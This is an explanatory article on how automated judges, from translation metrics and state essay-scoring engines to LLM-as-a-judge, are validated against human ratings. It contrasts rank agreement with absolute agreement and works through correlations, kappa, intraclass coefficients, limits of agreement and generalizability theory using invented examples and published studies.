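# Rank agreement and absolute agreement: validating automated judges against human judgment

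## What does it mean for an automated judge to agree with people?

An automated judge is a procedure that scores pieces of work in place of a human reader. It may be a formula that counts the letter sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, a statistical engine that marks school essays, or a large language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. Translation researchers usually call it a metric. Its scores are useful only to the extent that they can stand in for the scores people would have given. Researchers therefore check the judge against a sample of human ratings, votes or rankings, called the human reference.

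Researchers use automated judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest between translation systems, and in 2025 a record 36 teams entered. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the budget would not cover human evaluation of every entry. The organisers scored all the systems with a blend of trained metrics and language-model judges, then used those scores to choose which systems people would evaluate, typically 18 per language pair. For the rest, the automatic ranking was the official result.

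Essay marking has the same problem on a larger scale. Texas has used a scoring engine for written answers in its state school tests (STAAR) since December 2023. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports the Texas Education Agency's estimate that marking by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine scored 9.7 million reading and writing responses in spring 2024. Human scorers also marked a little over 28% of them, and their scores replaced the engine's.

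In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human evaluation of chatbots "exceptionally slow and costly" and tried GPT-4 as a substitute. One of their two sources of human judgments was Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In July 2026 Arena, the company behind the leaderboards, began publishing automatic ratings for new models while votes accumulate, which it says provides a ranking in hours rather than days.

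Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But "agreement" can mean different things. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists what earlier work has measured as alignment with humans: correlations with quality ratings, rank correlations between systems, agreement with pairwise preferences, and agreement with aggregated labels. The list mixes two separate questions, and a judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

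### What must match, and at which level

An automated judge can agree with people at three levels. Rank agreement, the weakest, requires only that the judge and people put things in the same order. Agreement on gaps also requires the same differences between scores, so that a system ten points ahead for people is ten points ahead for the judge. Absolute agreement requires the same scores. Each level guarantees the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, provides an example of rank agreement without absolute agreement. Three model judges and three human annotators all ranked the same three experimental settings in the same order, but the judges' scores on the five-point scale differed, with Claude Opus 4.7 marking below the humans.

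The other question is whether the scores are for single outputs or whole models. At the item level, each score is for one output, such as an answer, an essay or a translated segment. At the system level, each score is for a whole model and is normally an average over items. WMT's system score, for example, is the mean over segments of roughly 100 words. A Texas pupil needs the right mark on one essay, which requires absolute agreement at the item level. An engine can be accurate on average and still get that mark wrong. A contest organiser who wants to know which translation system is best needs only rank agreement at the system level.

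A judge that errs on many individual answers may still rank systems correctly, because errors in opposite directions cancel when scores are averaged. A judge can also put every answer in the right order and still rank the systems wrongly. For example, if people score system X's two answers 5 and 5, and system Y's 1 and 10, Y has the higher average. A judge that scores X's answers 5 and 5, and Y's 1 and 6, puts all four answers in the same order as people do but gives X the higher average.

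In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured agreement on both single verdicts and the overall ranking. Five language models re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems, all of which users had already voted on. No judge agreed closely with the voters on single battles. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, ran from 0.05 to 0.30. But the two judges with the highest kappas, 0.27 and 0.30, ranked the nine systems almost as the votes did, reversing 2 of the 36 pairs. The judge with the lowest kappa reversed 15. The item-level kappas therefore carried some information about the ranking, though few readers would have guessed a near-perfect order from a kappa of 0.27. The kappas also somewhat understate the judges' agreement with people. Han and Kim left out battles that users had called a tie but let the judges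 declare ties, so every tied verdict counted as a disagreement, and they compared each verdict with only one person's vote.

### Four systems and one judge

In an invented example, four chatbots, A to D, answer a large set of questions. People mark each answer pass or fail, and we treat their verdicts as the truth. They pass 40% of A's answers, 50% of B's, 60% of C's and 70% of D's. The judge passes 90% of the answers that people pass (its sensitivity) and 40% of the answers that people fail (its false-positive rate).

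Of 100 answers from system A, 40 are good and 60 are bad. The judge passes 36 of the good answers and 24 of the bad ones, so its pass rate for A is 60%. It is right on 72 answers: the 36 good ones it passed and the 36 bad ones it failed. In general, when people pass a share *p* of a system's answers, the judge passes 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.5*p*, and is right on a share 0.6 + 0.3*p*.

| System | People pass | Judge passes | Judge too high by | Judge right on |
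|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 72% of answers |
| B | 50% | 65% | 15 points | 75% of answers |
| C | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 78% of answers |
| D | 70% | 75% | 5 points | 81% of answers |

The judge ranks the systems correctly because the same two error rates apply to every system, so its pass rate rises with the true one. But it halves the gaps between systems, so neighbours that are ten points apart appear only five points apart. It also overstates every system's pass rate, by 20 points for the weakest and 5 for the strongest, and gets between 19 and 28 of every 100 answers wrong, depending on the system.

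### What each statistic picks up

Ignoring ties, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that the judge and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The four systems here make six pairs, and the judge and people agree on all six, so tau is 1. If the judge had swapped B and C, tau would be five sixths minus one sixth, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with ranks and correlates the ranks, so a system far out of place lowers the correlation more than a swap of neighbours does. It is also 1 here, and would be 0.8 with B and C swapped.

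Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. If the judge had passed 60, 61, 62 and 75%, tau and Spearman would still be 1, but Pearson would fall to 0.84. Pearson is 1 for any rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept, and 0.4 + 0.5*p* is such a line, so all three correlations are 1 for this judge.

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and people reach the same verdict. With 100 answers from each system, it is 306 out of 400, or 76.5%. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad. A judge that passed everything would agree with people on 70% of D's answers. Percent agreement also depends heavily on which verdicts are counted. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when they dropped ties and inconsistent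 verdicts, and 66% when they kept them in. Keeping them in also lowered agreement between humans, from 81% to 63%.

Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes answers. People pass 55% of the 400 answers and the judge passes 67.5%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.55 × 0.675 + 0.45 × 0.325, or 51.75%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The observed agreement is 76.5%, so kappa is (76.5 − 51.75)/(100 − 51.75), or about 0.51. For graded scales, essay scorers often use a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 0 against a 1.

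The last two statistics are in the same units as the scores. Mean bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, which here is +12.5 points. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a bias in the same direction. Mean absolute error averages the size of the differences and ignores their sign. On the four system scores it is also 12.5 points, because the judge scores every system higher than humans do. On single answers, with a pass worth 100 and a fail worth 0, it is 23.5 points. It is larger there because the judge wrongly passes 72 answers and wrongly fails 22, and these errors partly cancel when answers are averaged within each system.

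| Statistic | On the four system scores | On the 400 single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.53 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1 | 0.53 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1 | 0.53 |
| Percent agreement | not applicable | 76.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | not applicable | 0.51 |
| Mean bias | +12.5 points | +12.5 points |
| Mean absolute error | 12.5 points | 23.5 points |

In this example, the choice of level matters more than the choice of correlation coefficient. Pearson, Spearman and the tie-corrected form of Kendall's tau are all perfect on systems, but all fall to 0.53 on answers. They match on answers because the scores take only two values, and *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that the three coefficients are then algebraically identical. A paper that reports all three on pass/fail verdicts therefore has one piece of evidence, not three.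 Rao and Callison-Burch also show that kappa can only equal this shared value or lie closer to zero, and that it lies closer to zero when the judge and people pass different shares of the items. Here kappa is 0.51 rather than 0.53 because the judge passes 67.5% of answers and people pass 55%. The difference is small, and kappa would be the same if the judge's and people's verdicts were swapped, so it cannot distinguish a lenient judge from a strict one.

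Percent agreement, kappa, and any correlation or absolute error computed on items are the natural measures for detecting errors on single answers. Mean bias is the plainest measure for detecting the inflated level, because its sign gives the direction. The Texas Education Agency divides this bias by the spread of the scores and flags an engine when the result exceeds 0.15 in either direction. The invented judge would score about 0.26 and be flagged. The agency also compares the engine's exact agreement and weighted kappa with those between two human scorers, and treats a shortfall on either as a separate fault.

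No single one of the seven statistics shows that the judge halves the gaps between systems. A second judge that added 12.5 points to every system would get the gaps exactly right, yet on the four system scores it would have the same tau, Spearman, Pearson, mean bias and mean absolute error as the first. Either the bias on each system (20, 15, 10 and 5 points for the first judge, a constant 12.5 for the second) or the slope of the line relating judge scores to human scores (0.5 for the first, 1 for the second) distinguishes them. Some intraclass correlations, a family of coefficients from psychometrics, fall when judge and human scores differ in level.

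These differences also matter in practice. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) screened 54 language-model judges, first by correlation with human scores and then by kappa. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80, and only 27 of those also matched human raters on kappa. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics comparing its judge with the average human grader. On 15 model-written solutions, Pearson was 0.64, Spearman 0.49, the mean absolute error 13.1 points and kappa on pass or fail 0.40. Fifteen solutions are too few to make any of these figures reliable, but a reader who saw only one would get a rather different impression of the judge depending on which it was.

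Each statistic is also only as good as the human reference behind it. Texas raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026 after people re-marked the answers. Menchaca reports that humans had given 42% of those answers' original marks, although people mark only about a quarter of the exams. Schools chose which answers to challenge, so these figures don't allow a fair comparison of error rates, but they do show that the judge is not always wrong when it disagrees with a human.

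In the example, we assume the human verdicts are right, so any disagreement is the judge's error. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would still pick D as the best of the four systems, as people would. But if they had to release every system that passes at least 60% of the time, they would release all four, while people would release only C and D. If they were deciding whether D is worth a higher price than C, they would see only half of D's real advantage. And if they used the judge's verdicts to select good individual answers, they would let through 40% of the bad ones.

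## How does psychometrics separate consistent raters from interchangeable ones?

Psychometrics, the statistics of tests and ratings, studied disagreement between human raters long before automated judges existed. Two teachers can agree on which essays are better, and by how much, while one gives every essay one mark less than the other. Psychometricians call these teachers consistent, but they are not interchangeable, because a pupil's mark depends on which teacher reads the essay. In the terms used so far, consistent raters agree on gaps, and raters must agree absolutely to be interchangeable.

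### What each coefficient ignores

Suppose a teacher marks five essays 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of ten, and three automated judges mark the same essays. The first judge gives every essay one point less than the teacher does. The second has the same average as the teacher, but the gaps between its marks are half the size. The third matches the teacher's order, average and spread, but it puts the weak essays too close together and the best one too far ahead.

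| Judge | Marks | Spearman | Pearson | Intraclass, consistency | Intraclass, absolute agreement | Lin's concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Squeezed | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bent | 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All three judges put the essays in the right order, so Spearman's correlation is 1 for each, as Kendall's tau would be. A monotone transformation (a change of scale that keeps the order but may stretch or squeeze the gaps) cannot lower a rank correlation. Pearson's correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or a uniform change of scale, but it falls when the change of scale is nonlinear. Of these changes, only a constant offset leaves the consistency form of the intraclass correlation unchanged. The absolute-agreement form and Lin's concordance coefficient reach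 1 only when every pair of marks is identical.

Lin's 1989 coefficient divides twice the covariance of the two sets of marks by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. For the harsh judge, the covariance and both variances are 2 and the means differ by 1, so the coefficient is 4/5, or 0.80. The intraclass figure is 0.83 only because it uses variances with a divisor of *n* − 1, where Lin used *n*.

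The harsh judge and the squeezed judge have the same concordance, so finding out what to fix requires comparing coefficients. If Pearson is well above the consistency coefficient, the two raters spread their marks differently. If consistency is well above absolute agreement, one rater is more lenient.

### The two intraclass correlations

Shrout and Fleiss set out a family of intraclass correlations in 1979, and McGraw and Wong extended it in 1996. The two that matter here split each score into an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater, and a remainder. The remainder mixes chance error with any particular liking a rater has for an item, because one score per rater and item can't separate them. Let *I* be the variance between items, *R* the variance between raters in severity, and *E* the variance of the remainder. The manual for Stata's *icc*, a command in a statistics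 package, gives the formulas for single ratings, which in this notation are:

- Consistency = *I* / (*I* + *E*)
- Absolute agreement = *I* / (*I* + *R* + *E*)

For the teacher and the harsh judge, the variance between essays is 2.5. The raters' averages are 4 and 3, so the variance between raters is 0.5, and the residual variance is 0. Consistency is 2.5/2.5, or 1. Absolute agreement is 2.5/3, or 0.83.

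That 0.83 depends on the essays as well as the judge. If the teacher had given 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, a judge one point harsher would score 0.95. If the marks had run from 3.5 to 4.5 in quarter points, the same judge would score 0.24. The judge is off by one point on every essay in all three cases. Intraclass correlations from different sets of items are therefore hard to compare, even for the same judge.

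In the data that Shrout and Fleiss used as their example, four judges rated six targets. Consistency is 0.71, but absolute agreement is only 0.29. These figures imply that about 59% of the variance in the ratings comes from differences in severity between judges, 29% from real differences between targets, and 12% from everything else. With only six targets, the 95% confidence interval for absolute agreement is wide, running from 0.02 to 0.76.

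An example from McGraw and Wong isolates the offset. It uses the IQ scores of ten adopted children and their biological mothers, in three versions in which the mothers average 3, 9 and 15 points below the children and nothing else changes. Stata gives a consistency of 0.71 each time, while absolute agreement falls from 0.72 to 0.62 to 0.49. (Absolute agreement can come out slightly above consistency, as it does at 3 points, because the estimate of *R* can dip below zero when two averages are close. The table of three judges sets it to zero in such cases.)

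A reader who sees "the ICC" in a paper needs to find out which one it is, and the labels are unhelpful. Shrout and Fleiss's ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, and their ICC(3,1) measures consistency. McGraw and Wong call these ICC(A,1) and ICC(C,1), which are easier to remember. Stata reports absolute agreement by default if the user treats the raters as a random sample, and consistency if the user treats them as the only raters of interest.

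It is unsettled whether raters should be treated as a random sample when one of them is an automated judge. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue that researchers should seldom if ever treat raters as fixed, because the coefficient is meant to generalise to other raters like those in the study. That is reasonable for teachers, but it fits less well when a company has settled on one model and wants to know how far that model departs from people. The intraclass correlation would also be unchanged if the human and the judge were swapped.

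### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman's 1986 method for comparing two clinical measuring instruments gives limits of agreement rather than a coefficient. The limits are the judge's mean bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the item-by-item differences. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall within these limits.

The harsh judge has a bias of −1 and no scatter, so both limits are −1. The bent judge has no bias and limits of about ±1 mark. The squeezed judge has no bias either, but its limits are about ±1.5. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since five essays are too few to estimate limits reliably. Bland and Altman also plot each difference against the average of the two scores. For the squeezed judge, the points slope downwards because it scores the weakest essay a mark too high and the strongest a mark too low.

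The limits are in marks, so an examiner can decide whether they are tolerable without relying on a convention for what counts as a good correlation. They also separate bias, which is easy to remove, from scatter, which isn't. Subtracting the bias fully corrects the harsh judge's scores but doesn't narrow the limits.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a small medical study with the same pattern. Morjaria and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 mark 60 short answers under four prompts, and its Spearman correlations with human graders ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. Without a rubric for the specific question, its marks averaged 0.37 to 0.47 points too high on a five-point scale. With one, the bias disappeared, but individual marks still weren't interchangeable. Across the paired comparisons, human and machine differed by at least one point 65 to 80% of the time, and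 by at least two points 20 to 38% of the time.

### Who is better, and who has passed?

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, starts from the decision the scores will be used to make. It treats a score as one of many acceptable observations, which could have come from other raters, tasks or days. Raters, tasks and days are each a source of variation, called a facet. The average over all acceptable observations is called the universe score, and it takes the place of the true score.

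The error in a rating then depends on what someone wants to know. For a question about order, such as which of two pupils writes better, a rater who is equally severe with both does no harm. Only the remainder counts, and its variance *E* is the relative error. For a question about a fixed standard, such as whether a pupil has passed, the rater's severity counts too. The absolute error is *R* + *E*. Averaging over *k* raters divides either error by *k*. Ten Hove and colleagues show that the theory's two coefficients match the two intraclass correlations:

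| Question | Error variance with *k* raters | Coefficient | Intraclass form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is better? (norm-referenced) | *E*/*k* | Generalizability coefficient | Consistency |
| Who has passed? (criterion-referenced) | (*R* + *E*)/*k* | Index of dependability | Absolute agreement |

With a pass mark of 4, the teacher in the invented example passes three essays and the harsh judge passes two, even though both rank the essays in the same order.

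Researchers use the theory in two steps. A generalizability study estimates the variances, and a decision study uses them to predict how reliability would change with more raters or tasks. In Shrout and Fleiss's data, averaging four judges raises consistency from 0.71 to 0.91 and absolute agreement from 0.29 to 0.62. The gain in absolute agreement comes from averaging people who differ in severity, but ten runs of one language model are ten ratings from the same rater. Averaging them can reduce run-to-run noise, but if the model's scores are consistently one mark too low, their average will be too.

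Relative error leaves out severity only when the same raters score every pupil. If different raters score different pupils, some of the difference in their severity affects the ranking. Ten Hove and colleagues' formula adds a share of *R* to the relative error, and the share grows as the raters overlap less. When no two pupils share a rater, relative and absolute error are the same. The same problem arises when people and machines split the scoring, as in Texas, where human marks replace the engine's on some responses. If the engine were half a point harsher than people, the pupils it marked would rank lower than they should against pupils marked by people, even if it ranked the essays it marked perfectly.

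The model also assumes that each rater's severity is constant. Measurement invariance is the separate question of whether a score means the same thing for every group or system.

### What essay scoring demands

Automated essay scoring has long required both kinds of agreement. The best-known criteria come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). The quadratic weighted kappa between engine and human scores should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. The standardized mean difference (the mean bias divided by the spread of the scores) should be no more than 0.15 in either direction, the limit that Texas applies, and no more than 0.10 within any subgroup of test takers.

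Quadratic weighted kappa is algebraically the same as Lin's concordance coefficient, so it falls when the engine is too lenient, but too little to make a separate limit on the mean difference redundant. Suppose an engine's scores have the same spread as people's scores and a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with them. If its average is right, its weighted kappa is 0.80. If it marks 0.15 standard deviations too high, kappa is 0.79. If it marks half a standard deviation too high, kappa is still 0.71, so the engine passes on kappa but fails the limit on the mean difference. On a test with a cut score, a shift of that size would change the result for many pupils.

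The subgroup limit exists for a similar reason. If an engine marks one group 0.2 standard deviations too high and an equally large group 0.2 too low, the overall mean difference is about zero.

The thresholds are easier to criticise than the structure. Williamson, Xi and Breyer justify 0.70 because the engine then accounts for about half the variance in human scores (0.7² is 0.49), but this is a convention, not a finding about how much scoring error is acceptable for pupils. Weighted kappa, like every such coefficient, also rises when the essays vary more in quality. The comparison with human agreement becomes easy to pass when human raters hardly agree with each other. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) showed that noise in human ratings affects the usual statistics so much that evaluations on labels of different quality can't be compared. They recommended PRMSE, which estimates accuracy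 against the human score with rating error removed.

### Physics marking

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on several types of physics work. Five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) marked 771 answers to university exam questions, 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, and 55 scripts of five short essays each. The three models that accepted images also marked 1,400 plots from 100 coding assignments. The team averaged the models' marks to get a committee mark. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the exam and textbook answers, so the team treats those results as an upper bound on what a department could expect with real students.

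When individual models graded the exam answers without a reference solution, their Spearman correlations with the human marks ranged from 0.61 to 0.69, and their average errors ranged from 20 to 25% of the available marks. For the school and textbook questions, the team also gave the models a correct solution or a deliberately false one, for example with a flipped sign or a number wrong by a factor of ten.

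| Committee, school and textbook questions | Average error, as share of available marks | Spearman | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | 12.7% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| False solution | 31.6% | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Giving the models a false solution multiplied their error by two and a half but lowered the rank correlation by only 0.08. Yeadon and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that this leaves the ranking intact. The fall is larger than the confidence intervals allow for, and the models did not become uniformly harsher. Many of the new errors were 80 to 100% of the available marks, because the models gave almost no marks to correct answers that didn't match the false solution.

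The weighted kappas are more troubling, because four of the five models and the committee still cleared the 0.70 threshold when given the wrong answers to mark against. One possible reason is that the questions carry different numbers of marks. Any marker gives more marks to a good answer on a six-mark question than on a one-mark question, so if the team calculated kappa on raw marks, that alone would produce some agreement. The threshold offers little protection on its own if a marker can clear it with a false answer key.

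With the essays, by contrast, adding marked examples brought the models' marks closer to the human marks but did not help the models rank the essays as humans did. Human markers averaged 66.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The models averaged 52.4 with no guidance and 53.6 with a marking scheme. The team then added example essays with their human marks, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The models' average rose to 64.0, and the committee's average error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2. The committee's Spearman correlation with the human marks was 0.09 before and 0.03 after, neither distinguishable from zero.

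It is unfair to the humans to compare the committee's error of 3.2 marks with the 6.8 marks by which two human markers differed on average. The 3.2 is a distance from the average of five markers, and averages vary less than single marks. If the human marks are roughly normal, we can estimate from their reported spread and correlation that a marker who gave every script 66 without reading it would have missed that average by about 2.3 marks, which is less than the committee's error.

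The human markers did not agree with each other about the order either. Their average Spearman correlation was 0.05, and their intraclass correlation (the absolute-agreement form) was 0.035. The models' failure to reproduce the human order is therefore weak evidence about whether they can judge essays, since there was hardly a human order to reproduce. Under Williamson, Xi and Breyer's criteria, the committee would pass the test of how far agreement falls below the human level, at least by rank correlation, because human agreement was already near zero. It would fail on its weighted kappa of 0.07 and on its average mark, which is only 2.3 marks below the human average but about 0.4 standard deviations away.

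People gave human-written and AI-written essays almost the same average score, 66.2 and 66.4. The models marked the AI-written ones lower in nearly all conditions, which a single overall average would not have shown.

For the plots, the best judge depends on the statistic. Claude had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.91 against Gemini's 0.88, but Gemini had the smaller average error, 4.2 marks out of 70 against 6.6, and the higher weighted kappa, 0.93 against 0.80. Human markers differed from each other by 2.4 to 5.2 marks, so only Gemini's error was within the human range. With 100 assignments, the difference in Spearman correlation is too small to rely on, but the difference in average error would matter to a student.

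### The scale on the form

The scale that a judge uses also affects absolute agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so only the range changed. They chose an absolute-agreement intraclass correlation over Pearson's because Pearson's would miss a uniform shift in scores.

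The average of the human scores and the average of the model scores agreed at 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.84 on 0–100 and 0.81 on 0–10. Li and colleagues recommend 0–5, but the gap between 0.85 and 0.84 is too small to support that recommendation. The best scale also differed between benchmarks. It was 0–100 for sentence similarity (STS-B) and 0–10 for open-ended answers (MT-Bench). The evidence against 0–10 is somewhat stronger, since it came last on five of the six benchmarks.

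The differences between individual tasks are much larger than those in the pooled figures. On the 0–5 scale, agreement between people and models was 0.91 on sentence similarity and only 0.52 on MT-Bench. Yet their scores were closer together on MT-Bench, differing by an average of 8.5% of the scale, compared with 10.2% on sentence similarity. The most likely explanation is the same as in the essay example above. If the 25 MT-Bench answers were of similar quality, even small disagreements would be large relative to the differences between answers. The 0.52 matters to someone choosing between good answers, while the 8.5% matters more to someone who only needs a rough score for each.

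These figures also measure agreement between averages. The human panel's reliability on MT-Bench was 0.90 and the model panel's was 0.63. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which converts the reliability of an average into that of a single rating, a reliability of 0.90 for the average of twelve people corresponds to about 0.43 for one person. A user who replaces one annotator with one model should not expect the same agreement as between the panels. On the 0–5 scale, with all items pooled, agreement between a single model and the human average ranged from 0.60 (Mistral) to 0.82 (GPT-4o).

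Some models' scores were not interchangeable across rating scales, so doubling a 0–5 score does not reliably give the score that the model would have assigned out of ten. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and measured the absolute agreement between scales. The averages across models were around 0.94 on sentence similarity, but the average on MT-Bench was 0.74, and Mistral reached only 0.48.

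### Writing tests and the two kinds of decision

Several studies have applied generalizability theory to language models that mark writing. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI raters in 16 decision studies with different numbers of tasks and raters. With two tasks and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, and human raters scored higher in every design. Adding tasks made both more reliable, but adding a third rater helped very little. A testing agency would therefore probably gain more reliability by spending money on another essay question than on another model.

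These coefficients measure how well raters of one kind agree with each other, but not whether the models agree with people. Five copies of a model that all misjudge writing quality in the same way would still have excellent reliability.

That distinction matters for a claim about *Evaluating Large Language Models as Raters in Large-Scale Writing Assessments* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared human, GPT and Claude raters. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* that the study found higher coefficients for relative decisions, such as ranking essays, than for absolute ones, and that one or two raters per group were enough for acceptable reliability in relative decisions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the human and model raters "agreed on order but not on scale".

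The first finding was almost inevitable. Absolute error is relative error plus the variance in rater severity, so for the same data the relative coefficient is at least as high as the absolute one, apart from quirks of estimation. It is higher whenever raters differ in severity, so only the size of the gap is informative. A gap within each group also doesn't show how the groups compare with each other. Showing that people and models agreed on order but not on scale would require the correlation between their scores and the difference between their averages.

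Singh and colleagues make a similar claim about 242 customer-service conversations that three people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored on a dozen metrics. They find that human and model scores often keep the same order while the levels differ. However, this is the order of the metrics, not of the conversations or agents. People and GPT-4.1 both give higher scores for turn efficiency than for error recovery, but that does not show that they would pick the same agent. The correlation of 0.91 reported between people and GPT-4.1 on retail conversations also depends heavily on one metric, a count of turns, whose values are far larger than the rest. Across the other nine metrics, the correlation is about 0.70.

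### Separating severity from sensitivity

Item response theory, which testing agencies use to analyse exam questions, models a rater's behaviour in more detail than a single variance for severity does. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply a version of it for graded scores. In this model, each answer has a hidden quality and the judge has a threshold for each score. The further an answer's quality lies above the threshold for a 4, the likelier the judge is to give it at least a 4. A slope parameter sets how steeply that likelihood rises. A strict judge has high thresholds, and a judge that can barely tell good answers from bad has a shallow slope.

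Choi and colleagues then compare the judge with people in two ways. They take the range of hidden quality between the judge's lowest and highest scores and divide it by the same range for people. They also measure the distance between the judge's distribution of hidden quality and people's. They write that a similar range with a large distance indicates a judge that discriminates about as broadly as people but is systematically lenient or strict. The idea is right, but the distance may not detect leniency or strictness. If the team fitted the judge's scores and the human scores separately, each fit would centre hidden quality near zero. A judge that took a point off every answer would then have different thresholds from people but almost the same distribution of quality. The strictness would appear in the thresholds, but Choi and colleagues avoid comparing them because models often leave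 parts of the scale unused.

Before comparing the judges with people, they test whether each judge is stable when they add typos to its prompt, insert line breaks or swap in synonyms. They require a variation of no more than 10% between versions of the prompt and a reliability above 0.7. When GPT-4o scored the coherence of news summaries, its reliability was 0.94 but the variation was 29%. None of the seven models reached a reliability of 0.7 when judging whether a line of dialogue was understandable, and the highest was 0.53. In generalizability theory, the wording of the prompt is another facet, so a judge validated with one prompt is to some extent a different rater once that prompt is edited.

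## Why can a judge that errs on many items still rank systems correctly?

The judge in the four-system example was wrong on almost a quarter of the answers, and its errors did not cancel. It still ranked the systems correctly because its two error rates were the same for all of them. Any pass/fail judge with constant error rates across systems will rank them correctly if it does better than chance.

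### The pass/fail case

Let *p* be the share of a system's answers that people pass, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. With *s* and *f* in place of the example's 90% and 40%, the judge's pass rate for the system is

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it for disease prevalence and solves it for *p* to correct the observed rate.

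Now take two systems, X and Y, and suppose that *s* and *f* are the same for both. Subtracting one pass rate from the other removes the stand-alone *f*:

*q*(X) − *q*(Y) = (*s* − *f*) × (*p*(X) − *p*(Y))

If the judge is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one, *s* − *f* is positive, and the judged gap has the same sign as the true gap for every pair of systems. The judge therefore ranks all the systems correctly, although it shrinks every gap by the same factor, 0.5 in the example. If *s* equals *f*, every system gets the same pass rate, and if *s* is below *f*, the order is reversed.

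*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge as a "linear filter". The factor *s* − *f* is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. The stand-alone *f* raises every system's score by the same amount. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the judge overstates a system's *p* when it is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*) and understates it when it is above that point. For the judge in the example, that point is 80%. All four systems are below it, so the judge overstates *p* for each of them.

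A judge does not have to be accurate on individual answers to rank systems correctly. One that passes 55% of good answers and 45% of bad ones is right only 55% of the time, but given enough answers it would rank the four systems perfectly. A judge that passed everything would also be right on 55% of the 400 answers, but it could not rank the systems because they would all get the same score.

### Weak judges that ranked well

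In an early demonstration, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen automated judges with human markers on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The study used trivia because people rarely disagree about whether an answer is correct. Individual markers matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so any large disagreement between a judge and the markers came from the judge's errors.

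The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, had a Scott's pi of about 0.87 or 0.88. Scott's pi is a chance-corrected agreement statistic similar to kappa. Yet these judges' overall scores for the models they evaluated differed from the human scores by up to five points. Two much weaker judges still ranked the nine models almost exactly as humans did. Mistral 7B, a small language model, had a pi of 0.66 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. A text search that marked an answer correct if it contained a reference answer had a pi of 0.64 and a Spearman correlation of 0.99.

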